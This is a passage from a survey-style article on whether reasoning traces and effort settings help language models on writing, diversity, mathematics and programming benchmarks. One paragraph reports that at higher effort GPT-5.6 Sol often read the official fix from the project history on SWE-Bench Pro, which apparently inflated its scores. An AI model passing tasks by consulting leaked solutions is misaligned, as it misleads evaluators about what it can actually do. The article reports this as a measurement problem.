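Neither test is purely creative, since WritingBench's roughly 1,200 tasks include business, legal and technical writing, and HelloBench includes summaries and open-ended questions. But results for creative writing alone look similar in a newer model. On the leaderboard in NC-Bench's *AI-isms*, GPT-5.4 scores 91.2 percent for creative writing with reasoning and 90.9 without, while its overall score is 93.2 with reasoning and 84.3 without.

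*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) reports a more direct test of the trace, in which researchers made a model that had learned to think answer without one. The quality of its stories fell by 4 percent and that of its news summaries by 48 percent. Part of each loss may come from the unfamiliar format, so the trace itself may contribute less than 4 percent to the quality of the stories.

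### Plans without checks

To find the reason, Liu and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 identify five patterns in the reasoning traces: setting subgoals, checking an answer, backtracking after an error, working backward from the goal, and summarizing progress. Claude also judged whether each instance had helped, using the correct answer for mathematics and a list of criteria for writing. Checking and backtracking contributed a lot to correct answers on MATH-500, but on WritingBench the models mostly set subgoals and hardly ever checked or backtracked.

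This could mean that writing gives a model less to check, as the scratch-paper view implies, or that models trained with verifiable rewards learned to check calculations but not prose. Liu and colleagues favor the second explanation. They accept that matters of taste have no right answer, but point out that a model can still detect a missed instruction, a contradiction, a wrong citation or a repeated passage. They give the example of a model checking that its story is in the first person and under 500 words.

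The labels alone can't decide between these explanations, so Liu and colleagues trained a model to check and revise its writing.

### Turning criticism into a trace

To build the training examples, they had a writer model think about a request and produce a first draft. A judge model scored the draft against written criteria and described its faults. The writer restated this criticism as if it were its own thought, using phrases such as "Wait, I found that", then proposed a fix and rewrote the text. The judge scored the new version, and the researchers kept it only if the score had gone up. The process stopped after three rounds, or earlier if the score reached a target.

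The resulting trace contains the writer's original thinking, the whole first draft and the successful reflections. The answer is the final version of the text. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to imitate 3,000 such examples, chosen from requests where a model's text compared least favorably with a reference text.

They then used reinforcement learning on another 5,000 requests. DeepSeek-V3.1 compared each new text with a reference text and gave it 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. It also scored each reflection in the trace. A reflection earned +1 if it found a real fault and proposed a suitable fix that the final text carried out. Otherwise it earned −1. A losing text received no reward at all, which kept the model from earning rewards with good reflections and a bad text. For the others, the reward was

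reward = 0.25 × text score + 0.75 × average reflection score

This formula gives the trace three times the weight of the text. A text that ties with the reference and has only useful reflections earns 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.875. A winning text earns 0.25 if it has as many useless reflections as useful ones. If all its reflections are useless, it earns −0.5, which is less than a losing text with only useful reflections earns. The reward strongly discourages needless reflection. Compared with ordinary reinforcement learning from the same starting point, it shortened the traces by about 20 percent, and the writing scores still rose.

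### How much the reflections contribute

The full method raised Qwen3-8B's WritingBench score from 71.8 to 83.8, above Gemini 2.5 Pro's 82.2. Liu and colleagues also trained copies of the model in simpler ways, which help show where the 12-point gain came from.

| Training given to Qwen3-8B | WritingBench |
|---|---|
| None | 71.8 |
| Imitating the final texts only, without traces | 76.7 |
| Reinforcement learning on the text score | 78.4 |
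| Imitating a larger thinking model (distillation) | 78.8 |
| Distillation, then reinforcement learning | 80.2 |
| Imitating the traces with reflections | 80.7 |
| Traces with reflections, then reinforcement learning | 82.2 |
| Traces with reflections, then rewards for useful reflections | 83.8 |

Distillation followed by ordinary reinforcement learning accounted for 8.4 of the 12 points, without special training in reflection. Replacing the larger model's outputs with the traces built from criticism added 2.0 points, and rewarding useful reflections added the other 1.6. Most of the improvement therefore came from training the model on writing in general rather than from teaching it to revise.

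The best evidence that the trace helps is the 4-point difference between training the model to imitate only the final texts and training it to imitate the same texts with their traces. But this doesn't show that the model writes better because it reflects first. The version trained with traces also learned from the first drafts and the criticism, which may have improved its writing in general. As with Bhaskar and colleagues' chat models, researchers would have to test the fully trained model with thinking off to find out.

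The revisions also differ from error correction in mathematics. Liu and colleagues sorted the reflections that improved the trained model's texts on WritingBench into three types. About 70 percent improved general qualities such as completeness, clarity and depth, 20 percent corrected facts or logic, and 10 percent fixed a failure to follow the request. Less than a third of the useful revisions therefore corrected errors that a model can check, although the argument for the method was that writing contains such errors. For research reports, where the model could compare its statements with the source material, the share was 59 percent.

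One published example is a plan for a shopping center's anniversary. The first reflection identifies a conflict between a celebrity event and a light show, which would need the same plaza at the same time. The model can fix this by moving the light show. Later reflections add staff duties, more brands, technical details and performance targets. All seven revisions replace a passage with a longer one. Longer passages may make a business plan more useful, but they wouldn't necessarily improve a short story.

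### Votes between two modes of one model

If AI judges overlook what makes writing good, they could miss a benefit from thinking. Votes on the website Arena, where people compare two responses without knowing which models wrote them, offer a partial check. In the creative writing rankings that Arena (2026) published on November 22, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 1,489 with thinking and 1,482 without. On the usual scale for such ratings, a 7-point lead means winning about 51 percent of direct comparisons.

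Arena ranks sixteen models both with and without thinking, or at both high effort and the default setting. The thinking or high-effort version ranks higher for nine of them and lower for seven. It ranks higher for six of the seven Claude models but only three of the nine others. Many of these gaps are probably too small to mean much, but the rankings show no sign of a large benefit that AI judges have missed.

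Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a similar test with users who voted during their own conversations. Three Claude models scored 26 to 42 points lower with thinking than without, so the thinking versions would win about 44 to 46 percent of direct comparisons. The scores are adjusted for response length, formatting and loading time. Users tended to prefer responses that took longer to load, so the adjustment lowers the scores of models that pause to think. Before the adjustment, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 each had the same rank in both modes, and Claude Sonnet 4 ranked two places higher without thinking.

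All three models rank higher with thinking in Arena's creative writing list. This doesn't necessarily conflict with Scale AI's result, because Scale AI's users asked about everyday matters of all kinds, and its adjustments could account for much of the difference. Scale AI also found that thinking helped on difficult prompts and made little difference on easier ones. LMArena's *Studying the Frontier*, an analysis of votes up to December 2025, found that thinking models tended to do relatively better on experts' prompts than on general ones, except for Claude Opus 4.5, which gained more on experts' prompts without thinking than with it. A demanding writing assignment may therefore benefit more from thinking than a request for a short poem, but none of these votes test that directly.

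### What the judges reward

How well AI judges appear to match people depends heavily on how researchers test them. Liu and colleagues had three experts review AI judges' scores and reasons for 100 texts, and the experts agreed with about 90 percent of the evaluations. But the experts saw the judge's verdict first, and accepting a plausible verdict is easier than reaching the same one independently.

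Agreement was much weaker when people scored the work themselves. In *Tracing the Influence of Retrieved Literature on Scientific Ideation in LLMs* (Wang, Dutta Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026), three doctoral students and an AI judge rated the quality of 20 research ideas. The correlation between the judge's scores and the students' average was 0.31, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The students' ratings correlated with one another at 0.50 on average, so some of the disagreement comes from the difficulty of judging ideas. With only 20 ideas, both figures are rough.

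Bhat, Browne and Bingemann (2025), in *Creativity Benchmark*, collected 11,012 votes from 678 people who work in advertising and marketing. The resulting rankings correlated only weakly and inconsistently with those of three AI judges. The professionals had no strong favorites among the 16 models. The top model would beat the lowest, the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo, in only about 61 percent of comparisons. DeepSeek's ordinary chat model came first and its reasoning model third.

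A judge can mistake a longer text for a better one. When Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with ordinary reinforcement learning and an AI judge, the model's responses grew longer during training. This could have happened because the judge was biased toward length, because longer thinking improved the text, or because the judge correctly applied criteria that reward completeness and depth.

People also tend to prefer longer responses. In Scale AI's data, responses 2,000 tokens shorter than their rival won 20 percent of votes, while those 2,000 tokens longer won 67 percent. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) reports that adjusting for length and formatting changed the model rankings in an earlier version of Arena. These adjustments can go too far, because a longer response may contain something the reader needed. Still, a slight change in the length of the finished text could fully explain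 a difference as small as 0.6 points on WritingBench.

There is little direct evidence on whether thinking makes the finished text repetitive. Zhang, Xiao and Cao complained about repetition and over-explanation in the traces, which a reader may never see. The closest measurement is probably NC-Bench's score for avoiding stock AI phrases. GPT-5.4 scores 91.6 percent with reasoning and 91.1 without, and the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini scores 90.8 and 89.6. These small differences suggest that thinking has little effect on stock phrasing, but they don't measure whether a text explains too much or repeats its points.

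### Variety among ideas and stories

A writer who asks for ten ideas has little use for ten versions of the same one. To measure variety, researchers usually convert each response into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and calculate how similar each pair is. Diversity is then

D = average of (1 − similarity) over all pairs

If three ideas have pairwise similarities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.4, the distances are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.6, and D, their average, is 0.4. If the ideas were identical, D would be 0. D can be high even when texts share a plot, because their wording differs, a problem that *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (2026) describes in AI-written stories.

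Bhat and colleagues measured how much ten responses to each marketing prompt varied and found no systematic link between reasoning and diversity. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave the most varied responses. Responses from OpenAI's o3 were varied when it offered insights about a brand, but only average in variety when it proposed campaigns. However, they compared different models, which could hide an effect of thinking within a single model.

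Wang and colleagues avoided this problem by testing four open models from 2026 with reasoning on and off. The models proposed research ideas on 15 machine learning topics, either from the topic alone or after reading eight paper abstracts. GPT-5.6 Sol rated the quality of a sample of these ideas on a scale of 1 to 10.

| Model | Quality, off | Quality, on | Diversity with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
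| Qwen3.6 | 5.79 | 6.23 | Lower |
| Gemma 4 | 6.28 | 6.45 | Higher |
| Nemotron Cascade 2 | 5.50 | 5.69 | Lower |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 5.27 | 5.79 | Lower |

Quality rose in all four models, by an average of 0.33 points. The quality score is the average of four ratings. Clarity rose most, by 0.63 points, compared with 0.31 for scientific validity, 0.22 for significance and 0.15 for feasibility. Nearly half the improvement therefore came from explaining the ideas more clearly. The ideas also seemed more novel when the judge compared them with the papers the model had read. But in a smaller test on two topics, where the judge searched the web for earlier work, average novelty fell slightly.

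Average diversity fell about 3 percent, from 0.424 to 0.413. Reasoning may not be the only cause, because the sampling settings also differed, as they did in Gekhman and colleagues' test of Qwen3-32B. The software excluded the least likely tokens when reasoning was on, while the default settings used when it was off may have allowed more of them.

Other studies have found mixed effects on the diversity of ideas and stories. *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a chain-of-thought prompt increased the number of distinct combinations among 830 ideas from 85 to 152, while people produced 196. That increase came from a prompt, which can direct a model to explore, rather than from trained thinking. In *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026), turning on thinking made Qwen3's stories more alike, raising their similarity score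 from 83.5 to 89.8. But the Think version of OLMo 3.1 wrote less similar stories than the separately trained Instruct version, and the study concludes that thinking has at most a mild effect that depends on the model family.

Training may limit variety more than the trace does. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* reports that preventing a thinking model from writing a trace left its responses about as uniform as before on most tasks. The exception was stories, which became slightly more varied. This suggests that a trace can steer a story toward a familiar plan, but that most of the sameness is already in the model's weights.

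Changing the model's input has a larger effect. With reasoning on, Wang and colleagues found that ideas based on the same eight papers were 17 to 25 percent less diverse than ideas based on the topic alone. When they pooled ideas from different sets of papers, four of the five ways of choosing papers gave 3 to 6 percent more diversity than the topic alone.

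## How long a trace should be, and whether that can be decided in advance

Most of the comparisons so far are between one long trace and one short one. But users of 2026 models usually choose among several levels of effort, and a model that thinks for 2,000 tokens might do better or worse with 500 or 10,000. On factual questions, the first few hundred tokens seem to bring most of the benefit. On multi-step problems, the best length depends on the problem and the model.

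### Smaller steps and accumulating errors

Accuracy can rise and then fall as a trace gets longer, because splitting a problem into more steps makes each step easier but adds more places to go wrong. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When More is Less*, built a simple mathematical model of this trade-off for addition. To add the numbers from 1 to 7, a language model can do one addition per step and take six steps, or do three at a time and take two. If T is the number of additions, N the number of steps and M the most additions the model can handle in one step, accuracy is proportional to

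[(1 − σ) × (1 − T / (N × M))]^N

Here σ is the chance of picking the wrong part of the problem at each step, and it grows with T. The fraction T / (N × M) is the chance of getting that step's sum wrong, and it shrinks as the steps get smaller. The expression is raised to the power N because every step has to be right.

Suppose σ is 1 percent, the constant of proportionality is 1, and the problem is exactly at the model's limit, so T = M. With one step, the model always fails. Its accuracy is 25 percent with two steps, peaks at 32 percent with eight, and falls to 13 percent with 100. The accuracy of a model with twice the capacity peaks at 56 percent with four steps. In general, the best number of steps rises with the difficulty of the problem and falls with the capability of the model.

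Small transformers trained on such sums followed the predicted curve. On problems with 24 additions, one model was right 96 percent of the time with five steps and 68 percent of the time with 24 steps. When the researchers then rewarded correct answers, the model shifted towards five-step solutions by itself.

They also had ordinary Qwen2.5 models write 60 solutions of varied length to each of 30 hard competition problems. The most accurate length fell from 14 steps for the 1.5-billion-parameter model to 4 for the 72-billion-parameter model. For the largest model, solutions of the best length were as much as 40 points more accurate than the longest ones. That gap is probably overestimated, because picking the best length after seeing the results favors lengths that did well by chance. Other work gives the general pattern some support. *Why Does Reasoning Length Converge?* (2025) reports that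 the best length grew with difficulty in three smaller Qwen2.5 models, and the theory of Nadgir and colleagues also predicts shorter chains for more capable models.

It is less clear how much this applies to reasoning models. In the formula, any error makes the final answer wrong, and Wu, Wang and colleagues don't model checking and backtracking separately. If the model in the example corrected half its errors, its accuracy with 100 steps would be 37 percent instead of 13. Those corrections would require checks that lengthen the trace, so extra length can reduce errors as well as add them.

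### Long traces and hard questions

Hard questions tend to produce both long traces and wrong answers, so the two often occur together even where length does no harm. In the seventeen-dataset comparison, the five models' long traces averaged about 1,500 tokens on GSM8K, where 93.8 percent of answers were correct, and 13,200 tokens on AIME25, where 43.7 percent were correct. Yet long traces raised accuracy on both datasets, and by more on AIME25.

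Comparing several attempts at the same question removes this problem, and shorter attempts still tend to do better. *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025) reports that the shortest attempt was more accurate than a random one by an average of 2.2 to 15.7 points on mathematics, and more accurate than the longest by up to 34.5 points. On one easy programming problem in *SEER* (2025), the 7B distilled model's failed attempts averaged 2,037 tokens and its successful ones averaged 850. *Between Underthinking and Overthinking* (2025) reports that, for each question, accuracy rises with length at first and falls only when the response becomes very long.

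Even these results don't show that the extra length caused the errors. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at one question. In 60 of them it finds the right method immediately and answers correctly after 2,000 tokens. In the other 40 it takes a wrong turn and writes 6,000 tokens, but still reaches the right answer in 15 of them. All of the short attempts are correct, compared with 37.5 percent of the long ones. But stopping every attempt at 2,000 tokens would lower accuracy from 75 to 60 percent, because it would cut off the 15 attempts in which the model recovers.

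Picking the shortest attempt can still be a good policy. *Think Deep, Not Just Long* (2026) describes a method that runs several attempts in parallel and keeps the first to finish. With three attempts, this method would be right about 96 percent of the time in the example. But it works by selecting attempts that went smoothly, so it doesn't help decide how long to let a single attempt run.

### Answers under a token budget

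A forced token budget sets the length of a trace directly. Zhang and colleagues stopped long and short traces at the same number of tokens and made the model answer. On GSM8K with a budget of 200 tokens, short traces scored about 20 points higher. With larger budgets, long traces matched and then outperformed short ones.

Typical lengths explain most of this. On GSM8K, the 7B model averaged 183 tokens in the short condition and 1,439 in the long one. A budget of 200 tokens is enough for many of the short answers but cuts off nearly all the long ones near the start. The test shows that unfinished reasoning is of little use, which matters when output has a hard limit.

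Output limits were also central to a 2025 dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*, by Shojaee and colleagues at Apple. *The Illusion of Thinking* compared reasoning models with ordinary ones on puzzles of increasing size, such as the Tower of Hanoi. Ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better on the smallest puzzles, reasoning models did better on medium ones, and both failed completely on the largest. Critics replied that a tower of 15 discs takes 2¹⁵ − 1 = 32,767 moves, too many for the models to list within their output limits, and that some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution. Those models are long superseded, but truncated answers still distort comparisons of trace length.

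### Effort settings on exams and programming tasks

In the broadest recent test of effort settings, *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (October 2026), Sun, Kwon and colleagues ran eight models at every level they could afford, with ten attempts at each of the 30 AIME problems from 2026 and four at each GPQA question. The table shows average accuracy for three of the models. The last column is "xhigh", the level above high, for Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and "max" for Inkling, an open model from Thinking Machines Lab.

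| Model and test | None | Low | Medium | High | Top level tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5, AIME | 79.7% | 72.3% | 86.3% | 96.7% | 97.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, GPQA | 81.8% | 78.8% | 84.6% | 88.8% | 90.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, AIME | 55.3% | 96.7% | 97.7% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, GPQA | 82.4% | 91.0% | 90.7% | 92.3% | 93.1% |
| Inkling, AIME | 25.7% | 77.7% | 90.7% | 93.7% | 94.3% |
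| Inkling, GPQA | 67.4% | 65.3% | 81.2% | 84.3% | 87.9% |

Gains shrink as the thinking level rises, but scores show no sign of falling at the highest levels. GPT-5.6 Sol got most of its improvement from the lowest level of thinking, while Claude Sonnet 5 gained 25 points on the AIME between low and xhigh. Claude Sonnet 5 did slightly better with no thinking than with low effort, though the confidence intervals overlap. This may be because it wrote more of its working in the visible answer.

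Long programming tasks gave less regular results. On DeepSWE, a set of 113 such tasks, Claude Sonnet 5 solved 90 at high effort and 85 at xhigh. At xhigh it solved 7 tasks that it failed at high effort, but failed 12 that it solved at high effort. A task counted as solved if any of four attempts passed, so the model failed all four xhigh attempts on each of those 12.

Chance could easily explain this apparent harm. If a task has a 25 percent chance of success on each attempt, the model will solve it at least once in four attempts 68 percent of the time. The chance of solving it at least once at high effort but never at xhigh is 22 percent, even if effort makes no difference. If the 19 changed tasks were equally likely to go either way, a split at least as uneven as 7 to 12 would occur about 36 percent of the time. Sun and colleagues also say that such losses occur at rates comparable to chance.

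Higher effort also made GPT-5.6 Sol more likely to look up the official fix. On 44 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, another programming test, the project's history sometimes contained that fix. The model read it on 15.9 percent of tasks at low effort and 75.0 percent at xhigh, and its success rate rose from 61.4 to 77.3 percent. When the researchers removed the history and restricted network access, it scored 59.1 percent at both levels. Its apparent gain from more thinking may therefore have come mostly from reading the fix.

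Higher effort is much more certain to raise cost than accuracy. On SWE-Bench Pro tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol solved at every level, the average cost rose from $0.27 at low effort to $1.24 at xhigh. Turning thinking off didn't always save money. On tasks that GPT-5.6 Luna solved at every level, it averaged 21.5 calls with no thinking and 5.4 at low effort, which made the runs without thinking 4.6 times as expensive.

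### The same setting with opposite effects

In three tests from November 2026, higher effort helped some current models and not others. *CaveBench* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) showed models images from inside a piece of physics apparatus and asked what someone outside had done to it at each of six stages. High effort raised GPT-6.1 Sol's score from 59.5 to 74.0 percent but lowered Gemini 3.8 Flash's from 15.5 to 8.0 percent.

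Gemini's fall was 15 of 200 answers. Even if no question was answered correctly at both levels, the standard error would be about 3.4 points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the fall. But both levels had the same initial output limit, and Gemini may have reached it more often at high effort. Scores on individual pieces of apparatus changed even more. GPT-6.1 Sol rose from 40 to 100 percent on driven pendulums and fell from 70 to 50 percent on a test with stressed transparent plastic, though each of those figures is based on only ten questions.

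In *SciResearch-Eval*, Weston, Torres Contreras and Gongora (2026) had models measure a material's thermal properties with a simulator that sometimes left out part of the physics. For each property, a model gave a range that it was 95 percent sure contained the true value. The table shows how often the true value fell within that range when the simulator was wrong.

| Model | Default setting | Higher setting |
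|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 62% | 97% (xhigh) |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 49% | 90% (max) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 94% | 100% (max) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 39% | 45% (thinking on) |
| Gemma 4 31B | 22% | 21% (thinking on) |

Claude Opus 5.5 went from about 3,500 output tokens per task to 47,000. At the next level, max, its score slipped to 93 percent, but in 33 of 198 runs it had reached a limit on total input and then failed to submit an answer. When the researchers doubled the limit for those runs, the score rose to 99 percent, which suggests that the drop came from the limit rather than from longer reasoning. Length alone was not enough, since Qwen3.8-27B wrote about 70,000 tokens per task at its default setting but captured the true value only 38 percent of the time.

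*Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (Wu, Pappu and colleagues, 2026) found smaller effects on teamwork. High effort raised the scores of five of six models by 2.7 to 5.7 points and lowered Kimi K3.1 Pro's by 3.7. On tasks that required noticing an unassigned problem, Kimi's score fell by 25.7 points. It wrote more but used fewer tools, so it read less of the shared workspace and missed the problem.

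These differences arise partly because "high" means different things for different models. Sun and colleagues list several ways developers create the setting. For example, Moonshot's Kimi K3 loses reward in training when it exceeds a token budget for the problem, while Inkling learned to respond to a numerical effort value with a penalty on each token. A setting that works well for one model is therefore a poor guide to what will work for another.

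### Choosing by task type or difficulty

Using long traces for mathematics and short ones for everything else does no better than assigning long traces at random, according to a rough test based on Zhang and colleagues' appendix. If each dataset counts equally, always using the long trace adds 5.7 points of accuracy and 1,430 tokens per question. Using it only for mathematics keeps 54 percent of both the gain and the extra tokens. Giving long traces to a random 54 percent of the questions in every dataset would do just as well. The mathematics rule has no advantage because long traces add more tokens in mathematics as well as more accuracy.

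Choosing by difficulty involves a similar trade-off. The gain per thousand extra tokens was 6.7 points on GSM8K, 4.7 on MATH-500 and AMC23, and 2.8 on AIME25. Someone with a limited token budget should therefore start with the easier problems, although using the extra tokens on harder problems gives the most right answers. On AIME25, about half the answers were wrong with either trace, so much of the extra thinking achieved nothing.

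Choosing a trace length by task type or difficulty treats all the questions in a group alike. The next table shows how much a perfect choice for each question could add, using the shares that Zhang and colleagues publish for their mathematics sets. Two cells in their GSM8K figures seem to be swapped, because only the reverse order gives the 93.8 percent in their appendix. The table uses the reverse order.

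| Dataset | Always short | Always long | Perfect choice | Questions that need the long trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 86.0% | 93.8% | 95.9% | 9.9% |
| MATH-500 | 79.6% | 92.1% | 94.1% | 14.5% |
| AMC23 | 74.5% | 90.6% | 93.1% | 18.6% |
| AIME25 | 28.6% | 43.7% | 48.7% | 20.1% |

Knowing that a question is mathematical is nearly enough to choose the trace length for accuracy, since always using the long trace comes within 2 to 5 points of a perfect choice for each question. Part of that gap is luck, because a perfect choice takes whichever attempt happened to succeed. The potential saving in computation is much larger, because the long trace turned a wrong answer into a right one on at most about a fifth of the questions in any set.

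### A model trained to choose

Zhang and colleagues tried to capture this saving with SwitchCoT. A copy of the 7B distilled model reads the question and picks a long or short trace, and the original model then answers. To make the training labels, they answered each question both ways:

| Short trace | Long trace | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Short |
| Right | Wrong | Short |
| Wrong | Right | Long |
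| Wrong | Wrong | Question discarded |

They also made labels for different budgets so the selector could account for a token limit. In the published examples, the 7B model chose the long trace for the questions about iced tea and the round table. Qwen3-8B, given the same kind of prompt, chose the short one for "no movement, no yuks".

These labels can be noisy because one attempt of each kind isn't enough to distinguish a real benefit from chance. The selector also never learns what to do with questions that neither trace answers correctly, where the shorter trace would be best.

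In the main results, SwitchCoT scored 88.9 percent with an average of 556 tokens, while always using the long trace scored 88.2 percent with 1,174 tokens. Choosing the trace length at random scored 72.4 percent. These summary figures don't match the appendix for the same model. The summary gives 94.2 percent for mathematics with long traces, which is higher than the model's score on any of the four mathematics sets in the appendix. On social questions, long traces raise accuracy from 48.9 to 82.3 percent in the summary, but only from 59.9 to 65.3 percent in the appendix. Zhang and colleagues don't explain the difference. If the appendix is right, the summary greatly exaggerates how much accuracy is lost by choosing the wrong trace length, and therefore SwitchCoT's advantage over random choice.

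SwitchCoT did less well on kinds of task it was not trained on. It beat random choice by 1.6 points on trivia, 1.1 on the creative tasks and 2.2 on sentiment, using roughly as many tokens. These small gains are some evidence that it learned to recognize individual questions that benefit from thinking.

The baseline that chose trace length by difficulty was also weak. It assigned the short trace to GSM8K, MATH-500 and the ARC sets, and the long one to the rest. GSM8K and MATH-500 contain 96 percent of the mathematics questions, so the baseline used short traces for almost all of them.

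### Models that set their own amount of thinking

The answering model can also decide how much to think as it goes. *OptimalThinkingBench* tests how well models do this on 1,460 simple questions, such as the length of a one-meter rod in centimeters, and 610 harder puzzles and competition problems. On the simple questions, a right answer loses a thousandth of a point for each thinking token, so one that takes 200 tokens earns 0.8 and one that takes 1,000 or more earns nothing. The hard questions are scored only on accuracy. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the two results, which stays low if either is low.

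| Model | Simple, accuracy | Simple, thinking tokens | Simple, adjusted score | Hard, accuracy | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, thinking off | 95.9% | 0 | 95.8 | 14.0% | 24.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking on | 98.1% | 1,588 | 16.3 | 47.7% | 24.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, thinking off | 97.4% | 0 | 97.4 | 32.1% | 48.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, thinking on | 99.3% | 706 | 71.3 | 58.3% | 64.2 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 97.1% | 154 | 83.3 | 57.9% | 68.3 |
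| o3 | 97.5% | 235 | 78.6 | 65.0% | 71.1 |

Qwen3-8B gets almost the same overall score with thinking on as with it off, because thinking lowers its score on simple questions and raises it on hard ones. If it turned thinking off for every simple question and on for every hard one, it would score about 64. Choosing by difficulty looks very effective on this benchmark, whose construction favors it. The benchmark includes a simple question only if another model answered it correctly in all eight attempts, and a type of puzzle only if a small model with thinking beat a much larger one without it by more than 10 points. Real questions fall between these extremes and aren't labeled simple or hard.

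The table also shows that some models already adjust the length of their traces to the difficulty of the question. GPT-OSS-120B wrote about 32 times as many tokens on the hard questions as on the simple ones, and Qwen3-8B with thinking on wrote about 9 times as many. Thinking still helped somewhat on simple questions, where it removed about half of Qwen3-8B's few errors and nearly three quarters of Claude Sonnet 4's.

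Choosing the amount of reasoning before starting seems to be harder. Sun and colleagues gave models a task description and asked them to name the lowest effort level that would solve it. The models' choices were not consistently better than random ones. A simpler policy of starting at the lowest level and going to the highest only if the first attempt failed worked better. For every model on every test, it matched or beat the success rate of always using the highest level, and the median saving was 41.5 percent on GPQA and 25.3 percent on the AIME.

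This policy needs something that can tell whether an answer is right. Programmers often have tests to run, but on GPQA the check amounts to consulting the answer key, which a real user wouldn't have. It also allows a second attempt. Sun and colleagues checked how much that matters on DeepSWE, by giving every policy one retry after a failure. For Claude Sonnet 5, the results were:

| First attempt, then retry | Tasks solved | Cost per task |
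|---|---|---|
| Low, then low | 43.8% | $3.81 |
| Low, then xhigh | 59.0% | $10.99 |
| Xhigh, then xhigh | 64.2% | $17.61 |

Starting low still saves money, but it no longer matches the accuracy of using high effort throughout.

### What a fair comparison has to hold fixed

A fair test of these policies would therefore use one model with the same prompts, and give each policy the same number of attempts and the same access to a checker. It would count every token, including those spent on choosing a level and on failed attempts. Output limits would need to be high enough for long traces to finish, as the reruns of Claude Opus 5.5 show. The test should also compare each policy with a random one that uses long traces equally often, since a selector can look good just by picking the long trace more often.

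The mix of test questions also strongly affects how good a selector looks. If half the questions are trivia and half are olympiad problems, a rule based on task type will look excellent, and so will a selector that has learned only to recognize mathematics. On a set of only mathematics problems, the same rule would treat every question the same. To find out whether a selector can judge individual questions, researchers would have to test it within one type of task and a narrow range of difficulty, with enough attempts at each question to know which ones a long trace helps.
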